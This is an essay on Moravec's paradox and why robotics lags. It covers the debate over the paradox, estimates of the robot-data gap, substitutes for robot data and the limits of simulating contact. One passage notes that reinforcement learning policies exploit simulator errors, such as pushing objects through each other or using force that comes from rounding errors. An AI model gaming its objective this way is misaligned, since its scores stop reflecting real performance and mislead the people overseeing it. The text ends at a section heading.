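The true state of the room and the robot is x, the command is u, and w is every disturbance the robot didn't cause. The function f takes these and gives x′, the state a moment later. The sensors report y, which depends on x and on the sensors' errors, v. A Go program has the exact f and all of x, but a robot has only an approximate f and must choose u from y.

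This makes even diagnosis slow. If a robot that normally succeeds in 80 percent of attempts manages only 13 out of 20 one afternoon, the cause could be a software change, a loose cable or the angle of the sun. It could also be chance, which alone would produce a result at least that bad about 9 percent of the time.

But the same equations describe an aircraft on autopilot in gusty air, and autopilots work because they repeatedly measure and correct the error, without needing to predict each gust exactly. The problem isn't unique to robots either, since a program that books flights on live websites also works with a state that other people keep changing. The argument explains why robotics has moved more slowly than fields where everything happens inside a computer. It supports the view that the paradox is a long hurdle of scale or a cost barrier, but gives no reason to think that progress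 will stop.

### The parts that data can and cannot fix

Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (September 2026) lists technical challenges to keep in mind when watching a robot video. The video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Newman groups the challenges by ability, but it is also useful to sort them by whether more data could remove them.

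Data could remove much of the difficulty with vision. Robots still have trouble picking out one object in a crowded scene and judging where to grasp it or where it is safe to step. These resemble problems that have been overcome in image recognition. Planning is similar. A robot has to decide how to reach a spice bottle at the back of a shelf and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. Language models have become much better at this sort of reasoning, although Newman points out that they had a large share of the world's books and websites to learn from.

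Context is a less obvious difficulty. A robot in a nursing home needs to know whether a hitch in a resident's walk is normal for them or a sign that they are about to fall. General training can teach it what stumbling looks like, but no dataset contains that resident's usual walk. The robot has to learn this on the job, from a few days of watching or from a nurse's explanation.

Hands are mostly a hardware problem. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways. Some robot hands have as many as 27, but none matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a robot fingertip, but according to Newman, none has made sensors that small able to withstand heavy use. Learning may well solve the separate problem of controlling the hand, since nobody knows how to write down the sequence of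 movements needed to fold a shirt or flip an omelet. Robots on legs also have problems with strength, battery life and balance. Wheels make all three easier, but a wheeled robot can't step over clutter.

Some hardware faults appear only after long use. Understanding AI describes robots from Agility Robotics that had been working for a while when one leg began to fail whenever they crouched, then work again when they stood up. A circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Nobody would have predicted this fault, and a better policy would not have fixed it. But engineers routinely fix such faults by redesigning the part. Newman also writes about challenges that developers will have to overcome to build capable robots, which implies a mix of hurdles and method barriers that can all be solved.

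### Carrying a glass of water

A robot picking up a glass of water and carrying it across a room is a simple example of how the layers fit together.

The robot first has to find the glass. Clear glass is visible mainly because it reflects light and distorts whatever is behind it, and infrared depth cameras often see straight through it. Training on more pictures of glasses in more kinds of light should help, so this is a hurdle of scale.

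Next, the fingers have to stop closing when they touch the glass. If one finger arrives early and keeps moving, it pushes the glass over. As with the matches, the fingers may hide the point of contact from the camera. The motors' current gives a rough measure of force, and a fingertip sensor would give a better one.

Friction then has to hold the glass up. If two fingers each press with force N, the grip holds when

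2μN ≥ m(g + a)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the upward acceleration. Take a full glass weighing half a kilogram and a μ of 0.5. Lifting it slowly requires at least 4.9 newtons from each finger. If condensation makes the outside wet and μ drops to 0.2, the requirement rises to about 12.3 newtons. A thin film of water is hard to see, so the camera image may hardly change. The robot could squeeze hard every time, but it would then crush a paper cup. It needs some way of noticing that the glass has begun to slip.

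Once the robot moves, the water sloshes. Under a steady acceleration a, the surface tilts to a slope of a/g. In a glass seven centimeters across and more than half full, the water naturally rocks back and forth about 3.6 times a second, and shaking near that frequency makes the waves grow. The physics is well understood, so engineers could write a rule for smooth movement, or a policy could learn one in simulation.

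Then someone steps in front of the robot. If it is traveling at one meter per second and stops in 25 centimeters, it decelerates at two meters per second squared. The water at the front of the glass rises by about seven millimeters, and by up to twice that if the braking begins abruptly. Stopping quickly enough to avoid the person may therefore spill the water, and the wet floor then gives the wheels less grip. A team that tested carrying and stopping separately would miss this problem.

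Only contact and friction clearly require something other than more data of the current kind. A lid would deal with the sloshing. The essay on the packet of dates discusses such shortcuts, including dryer doors that open themselves. Its author considers them sensible for a business but something of a "concession of defeat" for anyone who wants a robot that can do everything people do.

### Does the list have an end?

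A robot meets the difficulties of a task in order, so they can seem endless even if there are only six and the surprises stop after the sixth. Suppose a robot has to carry a full glass. It finds the glass in 50 of 100 attempts and loses its grip in 10 of those. Engineers then improve its vision until it finds the glass every time, and it loses its grip in 20 of the next 100 attempts. Grip failures have doubled although the grip is no worse. Spills also become more common, because the robot now gets as far as carrying the glass more often.

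Even an endless list of difficulties may not matter much. One simple model ranks the difficulties from most common to rarest and assumes that the one at rank k causes a share of failures proportional to 1/k^s. If s is 2, fixing the first 100 leaves infinitely many difficulties, but together they cause only 0.6 percent of the original failures. If s is 1.1, fixing the first million still leaves almost a quarter of the failures. The list's importance therefore depends on how quickly the difficulties become rare, which a catalog like Newman's cannot show.

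The best recent test is a list of 15 tasks for humanoid robots that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. Most are trivial for an eight-year-old, and the list includes peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. But Understanding AI reported that its robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The robots also needed training for each task, and turning a sock inside out took 176 recorded examples, or about eight hours of data.

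In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. But this is weak evidence that new difficulties appear as old ones are solved, because Holson chose the tasks for being harder, and anyone can find harder tasks until robots match people at everything. The 52 percent is stronger evidence, because it shows that the earlier difficulties had been only partly overcome. Meanwhile, teaching robots a new task has become easier. In August 2026 the startups Generalist and Skild AI both announced models that can learn one from a single demonstration.

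Some of these difficulties have been solved well enough for ordinary use. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) lists robots that reliably deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, though robots are not yet deployed for most industrial and household tasks. Commercial robots can now navigate clutter, which took the Stanford Cart five hours a room. Handling objects remains harder. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* includes untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that still give robots trouble, and compares the field to an early stage of language models.

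That comparison is awkward for the critics, because before 2020 many researchers had a similar objection to learning language from text. They argued that words refer to things in the world, so a program that had never seen or touched anything would lack what it needed to learn language. Brooks writes that everyone had expected language to need this kind of grounding, and that the success of models without it stunned most researchers, including him. A reader of the essay asked whether robots might learn dexterity from enough video, as models learned language from enough text, but doubted it because there is no internet-sized store of dexterity to learn from and mistakes in the physical world have worse consequences.

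The language precedent is a good reason to distrust arguments that simply list what a method lacks, but a weaker reason to expect video to be enough. A language model learns from text and produces text, so its training data contain examples of what it has to produce. A robot has to produce forces, which video does not record.

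## The view that the paradox predicts little either way

People arguing about data mostly agree that Moravec's paradox describes something real, but disagree about how long it will last. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects that premise. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argued that nobody had ever tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. On this view, it can't be used to predict which abilities machines will gain next.

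Narayanan criticizes the broad version of the paradox that is now popular, that whatever people find hard is easy for AI and vice versa. Testing it would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then plotting the two ratings against each other. Narayanan thinks that researchers who find the paradox obvious are looking at only half of that plot. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers solve them every day without anyone noticing. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few serious researchers spend time on them. The remaining tasks are easy for only one of the two. They include soccer, which interests roboticists because human players show that it can be done, and web search, which attracts investment because it makes people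 much more productive.

### How a choice of examples can create the pattern

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four groups. For counts like these, a standard measure of correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, b the number easy for people but hard for machines, c the number hard for people but easy for machines, and d the number hard for both. If each group has 25 tasks, ad and bc are both 625, so φ is 0 and a task's difficulty for people doesn't help predict its difficulty for machines. If nobody discusses the tasks in a and d, and both are therefore counted as 0, the numerator becomes −625 and the denominator 625. φ is then −1, which is the paradox in its strongest form, even though the machines' abilities are the same.

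| Tasks counted | a | b | c | d | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Leaving out a and d | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | −1 |
| Keeping one in five of a and d | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | −0.67 |
| A different 100, where the difficulties go together | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | +0.40 |
| The same, keeping one in five of a and d | 7 | 15 | 15 | 7 | −0.36 |
| The first 100 plus 900 more that are easy for both | 925 | 25 | 25 | 25 | +0.47 |

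Selection can reverse a real correlation, as the fifth row shows. The last row is also a problem for Narayanan's side, because anyone can invent another 900 trivial tasks. The correlation across "all tasks" therefore has no definite value until someone says how to choose and count them. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, describes the same selection effect and concludes that the true correlation is close to zero. The effect makes a list of striking examples worthless as evidence for a negative correlation, but it doesn't establish that the true correlation is close to zero.

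Tasks also move between groups. The forum post lists protein folding and the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) as hard for both people and computers. But AlphaFold now predicts most protein structures well, and programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Narayanan cites NP-complete problems, which computer scientists have strong mathematical reasons to think will always be hard. Those reasons concern the worst cases as problems grow, though, and software routinely solves large ordinary cases that no person could.

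None of this contradicts Moravec's own sentence, which compared two named groups of skills and was right about the robots of 1988. Readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, made this objection. One wrote that the paradox contrasts physical reality with abstractions, and another that nobody had meant it to cover everything. Another comment was that Narayanan uses "hard" to mean several different things. Soccer is an odd example of an easy task because it takes years to play well. Searching through documents by hand is easy but tedious.

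### Erdil's attempt to make the paradox predictive

Even if the narrow version is true, no one can use it to forecast without an explanation of why it holds. Narayanan doubts Moravec's evolutionary explanation. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. Thirteen months earlier, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) had tried to repair the evolutionary argument so that it would rank jobs.

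Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought that the age of a skill could not be enough to explain how hard it is for computers. Animals have been communicating for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He started from how much information evolution could have stored in the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. Three billion base pairs at two bits each is nearer 750, but either figure is more than 100,000 times too small. Genes therefore cannot list the strengths of the connections. They can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, much as an engineer specifies a neural network's design and training method, but each person has to learn the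 rest from experience.

The same synapse count gives an estimate of the computation used to train a brain. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, a brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Erdil observed that leading AI systems already used more computation than that, and much more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Since they still did many things worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

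Erdil expected evolution to have produced the better algorithms for skills that had been under selection longest and most strongly. A skill should be hard for machines to match if it is old and if being slightly better at it has long helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but human reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but Erdil argued that it faced little selection before human culture, because being good at it gains an animal little when others are bad at it. He also expected machines to master a task sooner if they can train on far more examples than a person could ever see.

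The genome argument is sound, but it does not rule out inherited motor skills. A foal walks within hours of birth, with almost no time to learn. Learned walking controllers for four-legged robots often have fewer than a million adjustable numbers, which take up a few megabytes, so a genome could hold compact instructions for walking even though it couldn't list every synapse. Some motor skill may therefore come from inherited solutions rather than a superior way of learning.

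Nobody can measure past selection directly, so Erdil proposed using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Strong selection should have brought nearly everyone close to the same level. For instance, a mathematician can be ten times as productive as a colleague, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. People judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand out, so they mistake skills with a small gap for easy ones. On this reasoning, the wider the gap, the sooner machines should take over the task.

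Gaps in human performance are hard to compare across tasks without a common scale. The world record for running 100 meters is 9.58 seconds and an ordinary adult might take 15, which is a small gap in time. But the record holder would win every race, so the gap in races won is as wide as the one between a chess grandmaster and a casual player. Erdil admits that the proxy doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many.

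### What has happened since

Erdil expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the first work AI would automate, along with software engineering, novels, music and much of what senior managers do. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. Erdil did not include teachers and pharmacists in this later group, because they work in person but don't need unusual dexterity.

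For mathematics, this has held up very well. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939 in July 2026, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

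Software has followed the same pattern. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025 the best horizon was around 100 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because the tests had too few tasks that long. METR also cautions that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. Meanwhile, robots still don't do most household work, let alone plumbing.

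The theory may deserve little credit for this. A random ordering of the four jobs would put the right two in the early group one time in six. Erdil's essay also appeared a week after OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores in mathematics and programming, so anyone extending the trend at the time would have made the same forecast.

Another theory predicts the same order. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and couldn't put it into words. The skills that evolution gave everyone are therefore also missing from the internet, so the two explanations usually make the same predictions.

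A skill's evolutionary age and the amount of data available for it lead to different predictions when an old skill has plenty of data or a recent one has little. Image recognition is old and strongly selected, but once there were enough labeled photographs, computers matched people at it years before they could write a decent essay. Deciphering lost scripts is recent, and experts are far better at it than everyone else, yet it remains hard for machines because they have few texts to learn from. Both cases suggest that data matters more. Erdil's rule is consistent with both because it includes data as a condition, but it is difficult to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how much weight each of its two conditions carries.

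Narayanan's record is more mixed. In January 2026 *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* called AI reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research "very much unsolved". For research mathematics, that judgment lasted less than a year. The year's proofs also count against the idea that machines can't reason abstractly without the older skills underneath, since Claude has never picked up a pencil. (It did learn from the writing of people who had.)

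However, the essay offers another explanation that holds up better. AI may improve quickly only where it gets immediate, accurate feedback on whether an answer is right, as it does in chess but not in legal argument. Proofs written in Lean can be checked this way, so this explanation would predict the fastest progress in mathematics. But a proof checker can't judge which theorems are worth having, and *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to keep that choice for themselves. By July, in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan was saying that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He now puts more weight on how slowly organizations change than on what AI can't do.

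Narayanan warned against relying on the paradox for reassurance about robots. Researchers say that robotics is hard, so nobody needs to worry yet about lost jobs or safety, but they could have said the same about computer vision just before 2012. The claim that "there could be a breakthrough tomorrow" predicts almost nothing, because no outcome would contradict it. But Benjie Holson's first list of household tasks gives it some support as a warning about expert confidence. Holson chose tasks that required abilities robots lacked, including a sense of force, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots got through the tasks using only cameras, at a speed Holson called "wild" in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

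But Holson also says the robot might fail with a different table, light or sock. Narayanan himself stresses that new technology spreads slowly, noting that Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. If so, some of the comfort was justified, because people would have years between a breakthrough in robotics and its effect on their jobs. According to the essay, though, societies tend to waste such time.

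### Tests on samples of tasks

No one has yet run the test Narayanan describes on both mental and physical work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) has a section headed as a test of the paradox, but it supports the claim with selected examples such as plumbing and surgery, the practice he objects to. Several studies have done parts of the test.

The largest study is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It drew over 3,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what workers do, and had people with experience of each job judge the answers of more than 40 language models. The broad paradox implies that models should do better on tasks people find harder, but they did slightly worse on tasks that take people longer, a rough measure of difficulty. When a task took a person ten times as long, the success rate fell from 60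 percent to about 52, and in roughly three-quarters of job families the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 47 percent, which is consistent with Narayanan's view of open-ended reasoning. But the study first excluded tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save much time, which removed purely physical work, the half of the paradox that Moravec was most concerned with.

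*On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) found a similar trend when it tested a robot on household chores. The robot tended to succeed less often at chores that took a person longer to demonstrate, but the correlation was only −0.24, so demonstration time accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in success.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab, includes some that depend on quick perception. One obstacle was a pop-up window that kept moving. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. This looks like Moravec's paradox. Of the tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, 76.3 percent were also hard for AI agents. Of those that take under half an hour, only 11.1 percent were easy for the agents and 44.4 percent were hard. The evidence from the short tasks is thin, because the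 percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine tasks. The designers also filtered proposed tasks for complexity, which tends to exclude tasks that are easy for both people and agents.

A comment under the forum post suggests how these results could fit together. Within one kind of task, people and machines may find the same things harder, while machines are far better than people at some kinds and far worse at others. As a formula:

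M = D + bH

Mertens and colleagues mostly measured how much a task's difficulty for machines rises with its difficulty for people, and found a small positive relationship. Moravec thought that perception and movement were much harder for machines than chess, even at the same level of difficulty for people. The small positive relationship within kinds of task does not contradict that.

The best available comparison of D is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In early 2025, time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly than anything else compared, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. But models could already answer most questions about hour-long videos, so perception itself was not the obstacle.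 METR warns that its nine benchmarks were a selected group, and that testers may favor fields where they expect progress soon.

A fair test would need a list of tasks that nobody had selected for being interesting. Researchers could use O*NET with the physical tasks left in, or diaries of everything people do in a day, including the trivial parts. They would need to rate each task's difficulty for humans in at least two ways, by how long an untrained adult takes to learn it and how long a trained one takes to do it, and fix both ratings before seeing any machine results. Machines would have to meet the same standard of reliability on every task, so a single successful attempt on video wouldn't be enough. The researchers would also need to record how much data and money had gone into each task, since a task that nobody has tried to automate may not be hard. About 200 tasks would give an 80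 percent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.2 in either direction. If half of them were physical and each got 20 attempts, the test would require about 2,000 robot trials, which a well-funded laboratory could manage.

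## Whether enough of the right data can be gathered

If the paradox is mostly a shortage of data, as Physical Intelligence argues, it should fade as companies record more. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the size of the shortage. Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disagrees only about when.

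### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that companies use to train vision-language models. Text alone could account for that total. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Interviewed for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg attributed the whole 100,000 years to text.

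A robot's policy has to produce motor commands, so its training data have to pair each moment of video with the command the robot received. Ideally, the data also include what the motors did in response. If an arm receives a command to pull a drawer out ten centimeters and stops after three, the difference shows that the drawer has jammed.

The largest set of such data reported by August 2025 held about one year (8,766 hours). Many people and robots had gathered it in under a year. Goldberg observed that at this rate, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much data as ChatGPT. In the interview, he predicted only that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within two, five or even ten years.

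Eight hours of steering a robot yields at most eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report, but companies can collect data faster by hiring more people. If 100,000 operators each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 100,000 years' worth, or 877 million hours, in under four and a half years. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion. A two-armed rig costs about $20,000, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so equipping everyone would add $2 billion, for a total of about $19.5 billion. Technology companies spend far more than that on data centers.

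This calculation assumes that every hour of data adds something new, which makes the gap look like one a rich company could pay to close. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words on whatever the reader picks, while an hour of teleoperation may show only one towel being folded over and over. Xiaomi's technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes teleoperated data as highly redundant and concentrated on a few tasks and places. Varied data also takes a lot of labor to collect. For the DROID dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 350 hours of data in 564 scenes.

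### What each kind of recording leaves out

Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper sources. *Physical AI* compares them by how closely they match what the robot itself will have to do, and reports how fast or cheap some of them are:

| Source | What it records | What it misses | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's images, commands and actual movements | Fluent movement, since the operator feels little and sees with a delay | About 135 demonstrations an hour in one study |
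| Handheld grippers | Images from the wrist and the path of the gripper | The robot's arm and, usually, force | A few hundred dollars each; three times as fast as teleoperation on one task |
| Egocentric video | Hands, objects and the order of steps in real homes and workplaces | Motor commands, force and the robot's body | About 1,400 demonstrations an hour in the same study as teleoperation |
| Simulation | Everything, including exact contact forces, as a model computes them | Whatever the model gets wrong | The equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours |
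| Working robots | Commands, failures and real consequences | Jobs that robots can't do yet | A by-product of paid work |

A handheld gripper has the same fingers as the robot's, so its movements carry over directly. But a person can hold it at angles that the robot's arm can't reach, and engineers have to filter those recordings out. The gripper's advantage over teleoperation is also larger than the table suggests, because people holding a tool can feel what they are doing and so work at normal speed. People steering a robot from a distance tend to be slow and hesitant, and a policy trained on their recordings copies that.

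The main problem with egocentric video is that it doesn't include robot commands. One common way to fill them in is to track the hands in three dimensions and treat the wrist's path and the fingers' closing as if they were commands. The startup Dyna Robotics did this for its model DYNA-2, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue. But tracking fails when something hides the hand, and Goldberg thinks that recovering precise finger movements from two-dimensional video will remain unsolved for the foreseeable future.

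The other way avoids tracking. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 44,000 hours of video. They first trained one network to compress the difference between two successive frames into a short list of numbers, and a second to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and that list. The list is too short to hold a picture, so it comes to represent mainly what moved and can stand in for the missing command. These "latent actions" are similar when a person and a robot do the same thing. But they aren't in any robot's own units, so the team still had to train the model further on recordings from the robot it was meant to simulate.

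Neither method recovers force, since the wrist path is the same whether a hand grips a jar lid gently or hard.

Robots on the job record the right data in the right units. Goldberg favors this source and cites robotaxis and parcel sorters as machines that improve by collecting data as they work. Getting started is difficult because the general-purpose robots that would produce the most useful data don't exist yet. Most industrial robots repeat one motion all day, and their owners save little of the data. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell for one job, then letting them learn similar jobs.

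Robots can also practice without customers. That saves the operator's time, but somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt and check whether it succeeded. *Physical AI* cites a study in which, for some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than many hours of unsupervised practice.

### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulation, human video and handheld grippers are poor replacements for robot data. The title compares them to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

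A person has to design each substitute to resemble the robot's situation. Levine argues that what the model learns from it is therefore useful only for behaviors that work on the robot, that the substitute can show, and that occur in situations the model treats as the same as the robot's. A more capable model is better at telling the two situations apart. It learns that human hands do one thing and robot grippers another, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over to the robot. Designers can hide the differences, for instance by editing the hands out of the picture, but that removes information a large model could have used to generalize. Levine concludes that substitutes are a useful supplement to a large body of robot data but can't replace it.

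Levine noted in the comments that some readers thought this was obviously right and others obviously wrong. One commenter pointed out that a tennis player builds most of their skill in drills and then needs only some matches against strong opponents, so the question is how much real-world data a robot needs. Another thought that video of people might match a robot with human-like hands better than recordings from robots with two-fingered grippers do.

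A study described in *Physical AI* provides some evidence on the middle step of the argument. Researchers trained policies on a mixture of simulated and real images to push an object across a table. The best policies could distinguish the simulated images from the real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two helped, probably because a policy that can tell them apart can apply the right physics to each while still learning from what they have in common. So substitute data can still help a policy that recognizes it as a substitute. But these policies also had real data to learn from, and the benefit of adding simulated data leveled off unless the amount of real data grew too, which supports Levine's conclusion.

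Several companies have since reported results that seem to contradict it. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* included a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist pretrained its next model, GEN-1, on half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost recording devices, and no robot data. The model then needed about an hour of robot data to learn each of several tasks, such as folding boxes. DYNA-2, which Dyna pretrained on human video alone, needed roughly ten minutes to learn a two-handed bottle-cap task, according to topicqueue.

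The latest version needs even less data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average across ten tasks. With five minutes of data and very brief training, it reached 83 percent. The tasks were short and simple, such as unzipping a pencil pouch.

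At an hour per task, the one year of robot data that Goldberg counted would cover nearly 9,000 tasks. This is good evidence that substitutes can supply most of the training data for tasks like these. It is weaker evidence about a household robot, which would keep facing tasks for which nobody had recorded an hour of data. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried did not reach the same reliability. Other companies still use more robot data. Xiaomi, for example, pretrained on over 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, then added more than 10,000 hours from robots before teaching specific skills. Four difficult tasks then took an average of just under ten hours of data each, and the robot succeeded at them 75 percent of the time.

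In the 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine describes a different route, in which robots improve from their own experience at work. GEN-1 also learned partly from its own attempts, so the two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans.

### How simulation taught robots to walk

A simulator advances in small steps, often hundreds per simulated second. At each step it adds up the forces on every part of the robot and calculates where the parts will be a moment later. Contact is the hardest part to calculate. If d is the gap between two surfaces and f is the force pushing them apart, then for hard objects

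d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, d × f = 0

In words, the surfaces can't overlap or pull on each other, and they push only when they touch. Friction limits the sideways force to at most f times the coefficient of friction. These rules are difficult to enforce exactly at many contacts, so some simulators, such as the widely used MuJoCo, let surfaces overlap slightly and push back like a stiff spring.

Walking tolerates such approximations. The manufacturer knows the size and weight of every part of the robot, only the feet normally touch anything, and the ground is usually firm. If a foot lands badly, the next step can correct the error. One of the larger mismatches between the simulator and the real robot was in the motors, which respond late and don't always deliver the commanded force. In an early success in 2019 with a four-legged robot, researchers trained a network on measurements of the real motors and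 put it inside the simulator.

Other errors are harder to measure, so researchers vary them at random. If ξ stands for one set of guesses about friction, weight and delay, and J(π, ξ) is the score that policy π earns in a simulated world with those values, training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

maximize over π: E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

A policy that keeps a robot upright in thousands of simulations, each slightly inaccurate in a different way, will probably keep it upright in the real world. Some policies also learn to detect from recent movement whether, for example, the robot is carrying a load, and adjust its gait. A graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once, which has cut the training time for a four-legged walker to minutes. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained this way now routinely work on physical robots without further training. In 1988,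 Moravec named mobility as one of two areas in which computers couldn't match a one-year-old. Simulated experience has overcome much of that difficulty for walking.

### Why the same method struggles with hands

If the simulator's contact spring has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter, a push of 10 newtons makes the surfaces overlap by 0.5 millimeters. That hardly matters when a robot takes a 20-centimeter step. But when it inserts a plug with 0.1 millimeters of clearance, the overlap is five times the clearance, so a simulated plug can slide in where a real one would jam. Goldberg makes the same point about friction, which depends on microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass.

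The robot also has to handle objects its manufacturer didn't make. Nobody has measured the stiffness of each shirt in a laundry basket, and cloth can fold and touch itself almost anywhere. Random variation helps less here than in walking, because if the range of possibilities is too wide, the policy becomes cautious and clumsy. Random variation also can't make up for something the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that keep stalling as they pull open a kitchen drawer, although the simulated drawer opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper that the simulator lacks, and no choice of friction or weight would reproduce its effect.

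Reinforcement learning makes matters worse because it searches for any behavior that scores well, including behavior that exploits the simulator's errors. A policy may learn to push objects through each other or to use a burst of force that exists only because of a rounding error.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured how large these errors are. They slid cubes, dropped balls, flung cloth and twisted foam in front of 16 infrared cameras, repeating each experiment 20 times. They then rebuilt 14 of the experiments in three physics engines (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton), using measured values for properties such as friction and stiffness. In these results, 1 means that the engine was as far from the average real trial as a single real trial typically was, and lower is better:

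| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| Satin, stretched | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Rubber ball, bouncing | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Soft foam, twisted | 17.1 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Satin, flung | 128.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 |

No engine was best in every test. Isaac Sim was the most accurate for the turntable and by far the worst for flung satin, so accuracy on one kind of motion does little to predict accuracy on another.

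The table exaggerates some of the differences. Real cubes slid quite differently from one trial to the next, which makes it easier to score below 1. Measured in the same units, the best engine's error for the bouncing ball was under four times its error for the sliding cube, rather than the 27 times in the table. The team also left the other settings at their defaults, and an expert could probably have reduced the errors by tuning them. Still, the errors are largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects, all of which are common in a kitchen.

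Video models that learn physics from recordings can also get it wrong. Wang and colleagues asked six of them to continue a picture of a ball about to fall. In the most accurate model's video, the ball accelerated at 1.84 meters per second squared, instead of 9.81. The videos could still look plausible, much as slow motion does.

### Simulated data that did transfer

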